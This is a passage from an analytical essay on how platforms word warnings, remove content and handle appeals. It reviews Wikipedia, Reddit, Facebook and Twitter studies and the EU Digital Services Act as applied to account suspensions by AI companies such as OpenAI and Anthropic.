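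A personal tone alone was not enough. The personal message *with* instructions led people with little editing history to make fewer article edits than the standard message did, and it outperformed the standard message only among people with about four or more recent edits. In their abstract, Geiger and colleagues call personalised messages "much more successful", which fits the version without instructions far better than the version with them. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the version without instructions worked because it left them out or because it added a line about "people like you and me". The instructions achieved little in any case, as only 16 of 2,445 people went on to use the sandbox.

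Wikipedia's patrollers had long worried that friendlier messages would encourage vandals. Geiger and colleagues found no effect of wording on whether people received another warning within 72 hours. That is reassuring, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. For registered users who had received messages before, the odds of another warning after the personal message without instructions were about 0.6 to 2.6 times the odds after the standard message (95% range).

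Faulkner and colleagues followed this up in November and December 2011 by testing shorter warnings, more personal ones and a combination of the two. They studied registered users who had received a first warning and were not later blocked. Among those with at least five earlier edits, the new messages were associated with a smaller drop in editing over the next three days. But each comparison included only 64 to 70 people, and the researchers chose the three-day window because it often showed the largest effect, a choice that tends to exaggerate results. For the personal message, the printed p-value is 0.135, but the coefficient and standard error beside it imply about 0.007, so at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The study is weak support for shorter warnings, and its phrase "substantial gains" overstates the evidence.

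Wikipedia's editors ran 11 wording tests between July 2011 and March 2012, including one on spam warnings at all four levels. The two papers cover only first warnings, so they can't show whether the harsher levels stop vandals or only insult people who were wrongly given those warnings.

*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports a newer randomised test of a step that comes before any warning. When people with fewer than 100 edits or no account tried to save new content, some saw a prompt about references and others did not. Such a prompt can prevent a revert, and it accuses nobody because the user hasn't yet published the content. An AI assistant could similarly ask what the user wants done with a suspicious text, although OpenAI's rules restrict such questions.

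Companies can copy only part of the message that worked best, because it came from a person who had reverted the edit and could answer questions about it. If software closes an account and sends the notice, the notice can't honestly say "I closed your account." The company can still leave out tasks for the user and name a person who will actually reply. Researchers have tested other changes to notices on commercial platforms such as Reddit.

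### When flags share a cause

Wikipedia's graded warnings use harsher wording as evidence accumulates, as a careful accuser should. But the system counts flags, and a detector's repeated mistakes about one person probably aren't independent, so each additional flag may add little evidence.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest edits, and an honest newcomer makes four edits. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags all four is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. Wikipedia could then send a final warning to everyone with four flags and almost never be wrong.

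Now suppose the errors share a cause. One honest newcomer in 100 has an unusual style, and the detector flags half of that person's edits. It flags only about 0.5% of everyone else's, so the overall rate is still 1%. The chance that a randomly chosen honest newcomer gets four flags is about 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 1,600, which is more than 60,000 times higher than if the errors were independent. For a newcomer with the unusual style, the chance is 1 in 16. If the detector catches 40% of vandalism, as ClueBot NG does, that person will collect warnings slightly faster than a vandal, and further flags, however many, will not help distinguish the two.

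ClueBot NG has made errors of this kind. In the 2010 trial it flagged a constructive edit because it didn't recognise the codes that set colours on web pages. Until Breneman fixed that, anyone who often worked on coloured tables risked being flagged each time. The bot's page describes a false positive as "just a random error", which is misleading for someone who has been wrongly flagged three times, though it may comfort someone flagged only once.

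Graded warnings can also compound mistakes, because one wrong warning makes another more likely. Breneman thought that one of the false positives in the trial was partly due to the user's earlier vandalism warning. Experienced editors with a history of warnings can lose the filter that would otherwise protect them. A user who is wrongly warned again gets a sterner notice, even though the system may be repeating the same error.

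Deleting a mistaken warning doesn't fully solve this. O'Reilly's *Issuing Warnings*, part of a manual for Wikipedia editors, advises them to check the page's history for deleted warnings before choosing a warning level, and treats a deletion as confirmation that the user has read the warning. A user who follows the bot's advice and removes a false warning may therefore look to the next volunteer like someone who read it and carried on.

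Wikipedia's edits are public, which gives it a safeguard that private services lack. An administrator asked to block an editor can read all four edits and see that they were harmless. An AI company's users depend on its staff to review their conversations in the same way. If the retired teacher pastes in four suspicious emails in a month to ask whether they are genuine, the fraud detector may flag all four, and an automatic system of graded warnings would give her a final warning even though she was only being careful. An employee who read just one of the conversations would understand the other three.

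A company that wants to use graded warnings should therefore have a person read the flagged material before it sends any warning worded on the assumption of bad faith. If the reviewer finds a mistake, they should check whether the same problem caused the earlier flags and withdraw any warnings that resulted from it, so that the user's next warning is again at level 1.

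## Experiments with removal notices on Reddit, Twitter and Facebook

Wikipedia's tests of friendlier warnings reached only a few thousand people. Studies of removals and warnings on Reddit, Twitter (now X) and Facebook are much larger, with one covering 412 million comments. Most measure whether people break fewer rules afterwards, and they generally count everyone who received a notice as a rule-breaker. If the moderator or detector was wrong, a result that looks like success can be a harm.

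### How Reddit users take a removal

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set their own rules and remove posts that break them. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people within hours of a removal. A program collected recent posts from randomly chosen subreddits, waited three hours, checked which posts had been removed, and sent the users who had written them a link to a questionnaire. About 8% of those users answered. The final sample of 907 was 81% male, and more than half were under 25.

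Reddit didn't automatically notify people of removals, and 42% of the respondents first heard about theirs from the researchers. Sixty percent thought the removal was unfair, and 24% thought it was fair. Of those who added written comments, 37% complained that they didn't know why their post had been removed. One person had spent half an hour on a post and saw "no reason to remove the post". Another, who is autistic and had posted in a subreddit about disability, was sad that "no one will reply with any help or advice".

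About 40% of respondents remembered getting an explanation. These people were more likely to call the removal fair and slightly more likely to expect to post in the subreddit again, though the link with fairness was about four times as strong. Explanations that told people something new did better. It made no detectable difference whether respondents thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation, perhaps because human moderators often paste in prepared text too.

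The researchers were surprised to find that people who had read the subreddit's rules before posting were less likely to think the removal fair. Jhaver and colleagues point out that some rules are vague or hard to follow, and that some respondents insisted they had obeyed them. A few of those respondents were probably right, since someone who checks the rules and still loses a post has better grounds for complaint than someone who never looked. But the researchers, as outsiders to these communities, couldn't judge whether any particular removal was correct, so their sample mixes people who broke a rule with people whose posts a moderator wrongly removed. A good explanation might help the first group accept the decision while showing the second what the moderator got wrong, and an average over both groups would hide this difference.

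### Whether explanations change behaviour

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to see what people do after they receive an explanation for a removal. They found that explanations often taught people about a community's norms, and that users who received explanations tended to have fewer posts removed later. They recommend that moderators educate people instead of just punishing them.

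Moderators who explain their decisions may also do other things well, which makes the effect of explanations hard to isolate. Suppose that explanations have no effect, and that two communities each remove posts by 1,000 people. In the first, the moderators explain 90% of removals, and because their rules are clear, only 10% of the people have another post removed. In the second, the moderators explain 10% of removals, and 30% of the people have another post removed. Across both communities, 120 of the 1,000 people who got an explanation will have another post removed, compared with 280 of the 1,000 who got none. Pooling the data would make it look as if explanations more than halved repeat violations.

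Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people within one community. But a moderator may also be more likely to write to a newcomer who seems willing to learn than to an obvious troublemaker, and no database records that judgment.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to research on bystanders. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science. They matched people who had seen a public explanation of someone else's removal with similar people who hadn't. The bystanders went on to post more than their matches. This is a reason for moderators to explain removals in public, but if a removal was a mistake, everyone reading the thread also sees the accusation. A company that closes private accounts has no such reason to publish explanations, because there are no bystanders.

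Removals also seem to change behaviour when they come with little explanation. In the first half of 2025, the line "this post has been removed by the moderators" replaced more than 204 million Reddit posts. The line gives no reason, although some moderators will have sent one separately. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes University of Florida research which found that people tended to break fewer rules after moderators removed their posts.

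In a better comparison, chance would decide who loses a post. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) used delays in moderation on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Moderators there take varying amounts of time to act, so some offenders keep their comments longer than others by chance. Removal led to less rule-breaking. But the moderators usually reply to the person and explain how to appeal, so the effect could come from the removal, the reply or both.

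### Deletions near Facebook's threshold

Facebook's thresholds provide another such accident. In the summer of 2022, a Facebook classifier scored every comment between 0 and 1 on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they changed a setting. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and sent their authors a warning.

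*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used Facebook's deletion threshold to estimate how deleting a comment affects the later behaviour of the person who wrote it. Comments that score just above the threshold are practically the same as those that score just below it, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, the deletion is the likely cause. The threshold didn't fully determine which comments were deleted, because other systems spared some above it and Facebook deleted some below it after users reported them. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented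 0.12 violations.

The data came from 1.3 million adults in the United States. These are the estimates for people with no recent violation, who received only a deletion and a warning:

| Period after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in later hidings and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 days | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 days | −4.0 (may be chance) | −0.20 |
| 28 days | −2.0 (may be chance) | −0.19 |

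People whose comments fell just under the threshold made an average of 13 comments in the first week, of which Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23. Relative to these averages, a deletion cut commenting by about a third and further violations by about half. The fall in violations lasted the full four weeks. Commenting seemed to return to its usual level, but the later estimates are too imprecise to be sure. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also led the other participants to break the rule less.

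Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author. This may be because authors rarely noticed, like many of the Reddit users, and people can't learn from a penalty they don't know about. Or it may be because the hidden comments were milder than the deleted ones. Facebook hid and deleted comments at different scores, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right. We also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion, because Facebook always used them together.

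This is strong evidence that automated deletion with a warning changes what people do. It does not show that the wording of the warning matters, and it gives no reason to think a longer explanation would have worked better. In the evidence so far, explanations are clearly associated with a sense of fairness, but much of the change in conduct may come from the removal itself and from finding out about it. An innocent person still needs the explanation to appeal.

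Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured later violations by counting how often Facebook hid or deleted a person's comments, without checking whether those decisions were right. Mistaken deletions are probably most common among comments just over the threshold, because the classifier gives them the lowest scores of any comments it deletes. Somebody who jokingly threatens to kill a friend for spoiling a film might lose the comment and stop making jokes like that. The researchers would then count one fewer violation, even though the friend was never in danger.

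### Polite and threatening warnings on Twitter

Some companies may worry, as Wikipedia's patrollers did, that a polite warning will not deter anybody. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested this on Twitter with a preregistered randomised experiment.

In July 2020 the researchers looked for new accounts that had used words from a list of hateful terms, and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then took the followers of 27 suspended accounts and picked out the 4,327 who had used such words in at least 3% of their tweets. Each of these people received one of six public warnings or none. The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had set up, each with about 100 followers.

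All the warnings had roughly the same message, that Twitter had suspended somebody the person followed and might suspend them too. In a version quoted in Engadget's *Personalized warnings could reduce hate speech on Twitter, researchers say*, the sender wrote, "I suspect this was because of hateful language." The researchers then varied the emphasis, with a stronger and a weaker version of each type:

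- *Cost* was about what the person stood to lose. One version threatened little: "If you continue to use hate speech, you might get suspended temporarily."
- *Credibility* was about whether to believe the sender, who in one version claimed to be a professional researcher.
- *Legitimacy* was about respect. The stronger version began, "I understand that you have every right to express yourself," before pointing out that hate speech can lead to suspension, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021).

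On average, a warning lowered the share of hateful tweets from 7% to 6.3% over the following week, a relative fall of 10%. The average participant sent about 58 tweets a week, so this amounts to roughly 0.4 fewer hateful tweets per person that week. The effect had disappeared after a month.

The respectful warning did best, with a fall of perhaps 15% to 20%. Neither of the warnings about what users stood to lose had an effect distinguishable from zero on its own. But the differences between the types were small, and none of the planned comparisons between stronger and weaker versions found a reliable difference. The Popular Science headline *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media* is therefore stronger than the results justify. The experiment does show that a respectful opening didn't stop the warning from working. But the polite message still stated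 the consequence, so the experiment didn't test politeness without a threat.

The authors also suggest that the warnings may have worked not through fear but because people became more careful once they realised that somebody was reading their tweets. If so, a company could get much of the same effect from a neutral notice that its system has flagged something, without accusing anybody.

More than 200 people replied to the warnings. Some were angry, and others wanted to know which of their tweets had prompted the message, which the warnings didn't specify. Anyone the word list had wrongly flagged would have had particularly good reason to ask, because a list can't distinguish a person who uses a slur as an insult from one who quotes a slur that somebody shouted at them. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been false positives of this kind.

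Each warning named a suspended account that the recipient followed. The senders wrote "I suspect" because they did not know why Twitter had suspended it. The authors note that if Twitter itself sent such a warning after a mistaken suspension, it would spread a false accusation to the person's followers, who would be less likely to believe that the company was unsure. They suggest testing a version that mentions only "someone you follow". Before recommending the scheme, they would also want to know how often Twitter wrongly suspends people for hate speech.

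### Asking before the user posts

Twitter tested a milder message that appears before anyone has broken a rule. When its software judged a reply to be potentially offensive, the user saw the question "Want to review this before Tweeting?" and could send the reply, edit it or delete it, as MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021) describes. *Reconsidering Tweets*, by Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, evaluated the prompt in a randomised experiment. According to Twitter, it ran for six weeks, and people who saw the prompt cancelled 9% of the replies, revised 22% and sent the other 69% unchanged. Only 37% of the revisions, or about 8% of all prompted replies, were less offensive than the original. Over the whole period, the group with prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the group without them.

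Those 69 replies would be discouraging if all of them were abusive, but friends often insult each other affectionately, and some of the prompts were surely mistakes. We can't tell from the study how many. Mistaken prompts matter less than mistaken bans, because the user just presses one button and carries on. The question also contains no claim about the person or even about the rules. A 6% reduction seems worth that small inconvenience, and it suggests that a company with a weak detector should use it to ask questions before using it to punish.

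Neither the Twitter research nor Wikipedia's tests provide evidence that politeness weakens a warning, but they don't establish that polite warnings deter people better.

### Bots, people and team accounts

Newer evidence from Reddit points against companies making their notices sound more human, although Wikipedia's most successful message came from a named volunteer. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025, each with a message to the user. They sorted the senders by username into bots, shared moderator team accounts, and personal accounts.

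They then gave each user three scores between 0 and 1. *Self-censorship* is high if the person's posting fell much more steeply than people's posting normally does. *Resistance* is high if moderators went on removing a large share of what the person posted. The third score follows from the others:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance).

People who heard from a bot had the highest compliance and the lowest self-censorship. The average self-censorship score was 0.072 higher after a message from a personal account and 0.085 higher after one from a team account. These differences are large, given that the average was only 0.145 even among people whom moderators had accused of posting harmful or illegal material. Resistance hardly differed, because most people had no further removals.

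Zhou and colleagues think that people take a bot's message less personally because they see it as the routine application of a rule. They think a message from a team account, which is neither clearly human nor clearly automatic, makes people feel that an appeal is hopeless. This is a guess, because they did not ask anyone how the messages felt. Another possible explanation is that moderators leave simple cases to bots and handle the difficult ones themselves. The gap appeared for every type of violation, which is evidence against that explanation, but bots may still have handled the simplest cases within each type.

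The two sets of results are compatible if people value a human sender for offering an answer, as the Wikipedia volunteer did. A company notice that mentions "our team" but names nobody, as Anthropic's notice to Belo did, is more like one from Reddit's team accounts. On this evidence, a plain automated notice is probably no worse for the recipient if software made the decision.

The researchers also compared the language of the messages. Messages with warm, positive wording met less resistance, as did messages that gave a reason. Longer messages met more resistance, especially when the alleged violation was serious. When messages addressed people directly in a friendly way, fewer people withdrew but more broke rules again. The wording may not have caused these differences, because moderators may write warmly to people they expect to behave and at length to people who are already arguing. Most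 of the patterns were similar for every type of violation. Of 480 tests for a difference, only 33 held up after correction for the number of tests. The safest conclusion is that messages should give a reason and be short.

### Fair procedures and poor appeals

Much of this research draws on the theory of procedural justice, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed to explain why people obey the law. It holds that people are more willing to follow rules they consider legitimate and fairly enforced. In *Social media governance*, Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to people whose posts Facebook had taken down. Their two studies suggest that people break fewer rules later if they consider the procedure fair.

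Ratings of fairness are weak evidence that a fairer procedure would reduce rule-breaking. Someone who broadly agrees with Facebook's rules may both rate the procedure as fairer and break fewer rules, whatever Facebook does. Changing the procedure might then do little to affect the behavior of people who disagree with the rules.

Another problem for anyone studying mistakes is that Tyler and colleagues call the people they studied offenders. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, which Katsaros and Tyler co-wrote with others, reports a survey of 10,487 people whom it describes as rule violators. A wrongly accused person who answered that the process was unjust would have been right, but data like these would not distinguish that person from an offender with a bad attitude.

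Many people don't appeal, even though an appeal is the part of the procedure that ought to help a wrongly accused user most. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) summarises a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer. Those who did appeal had difficulties with the process.

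As Belo found, it is hard to appeal against a decision that nobody has explained. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells people only that a post broke the Community Guidelines, and added, "You click a button to appeal, and what happens after that, you don't know." By contrast, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lance Brown Eyes had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account. Facebook required people to use their real names. Someone accused of using a false name can send an identity document, but someone accused only of breaking the guidelines has nothing to send.

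In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested in 2020 whether a better appeal could make up for these failings. In a large online experiment, they compared several appeal designs and asked people how fair, accountable and trustworthy the automated decision seemed, and how much control they felt they had. No design made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal at all.

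The experiment measured impressions, but the main purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes. An appeal that feels unfair is still worth having if it restores the right accounts. The experiment does show that a nicer appeal form can't make a bad decision acceptable.

Giving people room to explain themselves is still useful to the reviewer. *AppealMod* (2023) notes that most appeal systems don't provide this space, and that people who get it use it to defend their behaviour, add context or question the rules. The paper describes a Reddit system designed to save moderators' time by making appealing a little harder. Extra questions may put off people who appeal out of habit or malice, but they may also put off innocent people who already suspect that nobody will read the answers. A company that adds such questions should therefore promise a reply from a person.

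There is less evidence on appeals than on removals, but it leans towards improving the reasons given in notices before improving the appeals process. An appeal form can't tell users the specific accusation that the notice left out.

### When the user did nothing wrong

The outcomes in these studies can have the opposite meaning for somebody who was innocent:

| What researchers observe | If the person broke a rule | If the detector was wrong |
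|---|---|---|
| Fewer later violations | The person has learned the rule | The person may now avoid harmless words or topics |
| More later violations | The person is ignoring the rule | The detector may be repeating its mistake |
| Less posting | A price that may be worth paying | A plain loss |
| A complaint that the decision was unfair | Perhaps a misunderstanding | A correct judgment |

Suppose an AI company warns the retired teacher for pasting in the scam email, and she stops asking its assistant about suspicious messages. The warning counts as a success in the company's figures because she has no further flags, but she is now more likely to lose money to the next scam.

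Including innocent people in a study can make a notice look more effective than it is. If a blunt warning had no effect on real violators but frightened half of the innocent recipients into silence, later flags would still fall, and a company that looked only at flags would conclude that blunt warnings work. The Facebook study is less open to this objection than most because it also tracked how much people commented, but it couldn't show which of the people who went quiet had done nothing wrong.

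A company could study innocent recipients separately. It could randomly send one of two versions of a warning to each of 10,000 people flagged by its detector. Reviewers who don't know which version each person received would then read the cases and decide which flags were wrong. If 10% were wrong, about 500 innocent people would have received each version. That is enough to detect a difference between appeal rates of 20% and 28%, but not between 20% and 22%. The company could also compare how many innocent people in each group stopped using the service.

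A test of the notice's wording should measure whether it discourages people from appealing, so the company can't study only those who appealed and won, even though reading 10,000 cases is expensive. The company should run the test on warnings, not closures, because innocent people in the test would have to wait for the reviewers before anyone corrected the mistake.

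## The European Union's duty to give reasons and hear appeals

In much of the world, a company can close an account without giving the reason in its notice, as Anthropic did with Belo. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets a legal minimum for what many notices must contain and what many companies must do when a user objects. The Act protects users in the EU, so it would not have helped Belo in Argentina or Jasmine Ault in Toronto.

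The main ideas behind these duties are older than the law. In 2018 a group of campaigners and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that asked online platforms to tell each user which rule their content broke and how the company found the content, and to offer an appeal to somebody who had no part in the first decision. A 2021 revision added that companies should use automated processes only when they have high enough confidence in their accuracy. The DSA made notices and appeals legal duties, but it has no explicit equivalent of the condition on accuracy.

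### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. In the text published by the Council of the EU, four kinds of decision trigger it: removing, hiding or demoting content, stopping payments, suspending or ending the service, and suspending or closing an account. By the time the restriction begins, the company must send the user a statement of reasons that gives:

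- what the restriction is, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts the company relied on, including whether it acted on somebody's report or on its own initiative
- any use of automation, both in finding the content and in making the decision
- the law or rule concerned, and why the company considers that the content breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision

The statement must also be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. Meta's notice to the Calgary DJ Talon Doak would probably not have met this requirement, because it named a rule but did not identify a post.

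The company owes no statement in three cases: when it has no electronic contact details for the user, when it is carrying out an official order against illegal content, and when the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. If the company's detector mistakes a newsletter for spam, the company will also believe that it owes the writer no explanation.

Article 17 also doesn't cover refusals or warnings, though either can feel like an accusation. A refusal by an AI assistant doesn't restrict anything the user has posted, and a warning leaves the account open. (OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, but only for its statistics.) The restriction must also result from information the user provided, so a company that closes an account because it suspects a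 hijacking, or thinks the owner lives in an unsupported country, might argue that Article 17 doesn't apply.

Suppose that the retired teacher lives in Lyon and that an AI company suspends her account over the scam email she pasted in. If the company also has to offer appeals, it could meet its duties like this:

> We have suspended your account in all countries from 3 May to 17 May. On 3 May our automated system flagged an email that you had pasted into a chat, beginning "Your card has been blocked", and suspended your account. Nobody had reported you, and no employee has read the conversation. We acted because the email appears to be phishing, which section 4 of our usage policy prohibits. The email asks readers to enter their card details on a false bank page. If we have misunderstood, we would like to know why you pasted it. You can complain free of charge until 3 November, and a member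 of staff will read your complaint. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court.

This notice is much better than those that users of OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The teacher knows which email caused the problem and can explain it in one sentence. The notice makes no claim about her intentions, and the law doesn't require one. Article 17 of the DSA refers to "allegedly illegal content" and to "alleged incompatibility" with a company's terms, so it doesn't require a company to say "you violated our policy".

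But she can't learn from the notice how likely the detector was to be right. On the invented service with 10 million users, 9% of one detector's flags were correct, compared with 91% of the other's. A company could send the same notice with either detector and comply with Article 17. It must disclose that software made the decision, but it doesn't have to disclose the score, the threshold or how often such flags are wrong.

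Article 15 of the Act requires companies' public reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated systems. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said its moderation model had improved by 42% on a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught. If that is a relative gain, the score could have risen from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.65 to 0.92. Neither result would show what share of flagged people were innocent. OpenAI also said that violations which may lead to closure typically come from manual review, but it gave no error rate for the reviewers either.

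### Complaints, outside bodies and warnings

The duties to hear appeals cover fewer companies than the duty to give reasons. They apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, and they exempt most small firms.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. If the complaint shows that the content broke no rule or that the user's conduct didn't justify the penalty, the platform must promptly reverse its decision. It must give reasons whether or not it reverses the decision. It must also decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. That would rule out purely automatic rejections within seconds, like those some OpenAI and Meta users suspect they received. It less clearly rules out an overworked employee approving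 whatever the software recommends. Unlike the Santa Clara Principles, Article 20 doesn't require a different reviewer from the first one.

A user can also take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and normally decide within 90 days. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. A platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but a user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The decisions are not binding, though both sides must take part in good faith.

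Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must consider how many such items the person posted, what share of the person's content these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share is sensible because a heavy user will collect more false flags than a light one. But the duty to warn first applies to manifestly illegal content, and a company's own rules can still allow it to close an account after one serious flag.

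The same article requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones. OpenAI also tells users that misusing its complaints process may lead to action. These measures are a reasonable defence against nuisance complaints, but an innocent person whose appeals keep failing could be mistaken for someone misusing the process.

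### What happens in practice

Platforms must send copies of their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that a sizeable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gives platforms a great deal of discretion over how much they disclose. Platforms choose most of their answers from fixed lists, including whether automation played a part, and the form has no field for how confident the detector was. These studies can show whether platforms filled in the form, but not whether an accused person could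 understand the notice or whether the accusation was true.

The outside bodies come closer to testing the accusations. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, an Article 21 body, received more than 24,000 disputes and made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of those decisions (72%), the Centre found for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overruled the platform in 1,714 (59%).

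Adding the two groups together would give users a success rate of 88%. That figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the evidence. Even the 59% needs dividing up, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted the platform to take down somebody else's post:

| What the platform had done | Cases decided after review | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Left up content that a user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
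| Removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last two rows cover people whom a platform had accused of something. The 35% reversal rate doesn't mean that a third of all suspensions are wrong, for the same reasons that any reversal rate misleads. It also comes from a small sample, because the Centre could review fewer than 3% of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes it received about suspended accounts.

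The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. In one case TikTok supplied a post from a Romanian user whom it had suspended for hate speech. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the Centre's decision. A platform that can't produce the disputed post for an outside reviewer may also struggle to review its own decision properly.

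The Centre doesn't hear cases about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so someone accused as Doak was, or hacked as Athenia Rodney was in New York, would have to go elsewhere even if they lived in the EU. Hungary's dispute body has also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after it was hacked, reasoning that there was no separate decision to challenge.

User Rights, a body in Berlin, reports similar problems. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply that content, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, nearly all of them in the user's favour. Eder, Russo and colleagues have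 an interest in the system's success, since they work either for User Rights or for Tremau, which sells moderation software and compliance advice. They are nonetheless open about its main weakness: complainants ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% at Meta's platforms.

A decision in the user's favour therefore does little if the platform ignores it, but some complaints are resolved without one. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended that way. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Many of these users may only have needed someone to read their explanation, which should have happened during the platform's internal complaint process.

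In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals on Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA because users appeared unable to add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law and pointed to changes it had made to its appeals. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Wrongly accused users need the chance to explain because the evidence that clears them is often something the detector had no access to, such as a doctor's request for a photograph.

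### Whether the rules reach AI assistants

EU lawmakers wrote the DSA with social networks and marketplaces in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to chatbots. Article 17 would cover a private conversation with ChatGPT only if OpenAI counts as hosting the conversation.

Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition of hosting, because the model produces the text users ask for and the company isn't just storing what somebody gave it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a service can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral towards users' content, for example by promoting it. Hacker and colleagues drew on this ruling, since writing new content goes further than promoting users' content.

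*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) accepts this for the model's answers but not for what users enter. People type prompts, return to saved conversations and expect the service to remember what they wrote a minute ago, so they implicitly ask the company to store it. The case is stronger for custom GPTs, because someone who creates one plainly wants OpenAI to keep it. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for others.

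The argument about inputs seems more relevant to the teacher, because the detector flagged the text she pasted into the chat, not the model's reply. But storing that text is only enough to trigger Article 17, the duty to give reasons. The right to an appeal depends on the service being an online platform, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that private prompts don't meet that definition because nobody publishes them, while custom GPTs in the public store do. On their reading, the teacher would have a right to reasons but perhaps not to an appeal supervised by staff. A neighbour who published a custom GPT for spotting scams would have both rights if OpenAI took it down. This is odd, because losing a whole account could hurt the teacher more than losing one custom GPT would hurt the neighbour.

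OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much of their services they treat as covered by the Act. OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, search, custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. In it, OpenAI tells users that they may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20 but doesn't specify which. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said it "generally" offered human review of appeals against closures. Anthropic maintains that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and its overview for 2025 doesn't list them. A customer in the EU who loses a Claude account may therefore be unable to tell whether the law entitles them to an explanation. OpenAI's general promise that it "may" notify people with reasons is weaker than Article 17, which requires a statement of reasons wherever it applies.

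On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which put it under the Act's strictest rules. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million a month in the six months to 30 September. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for the additional duties.

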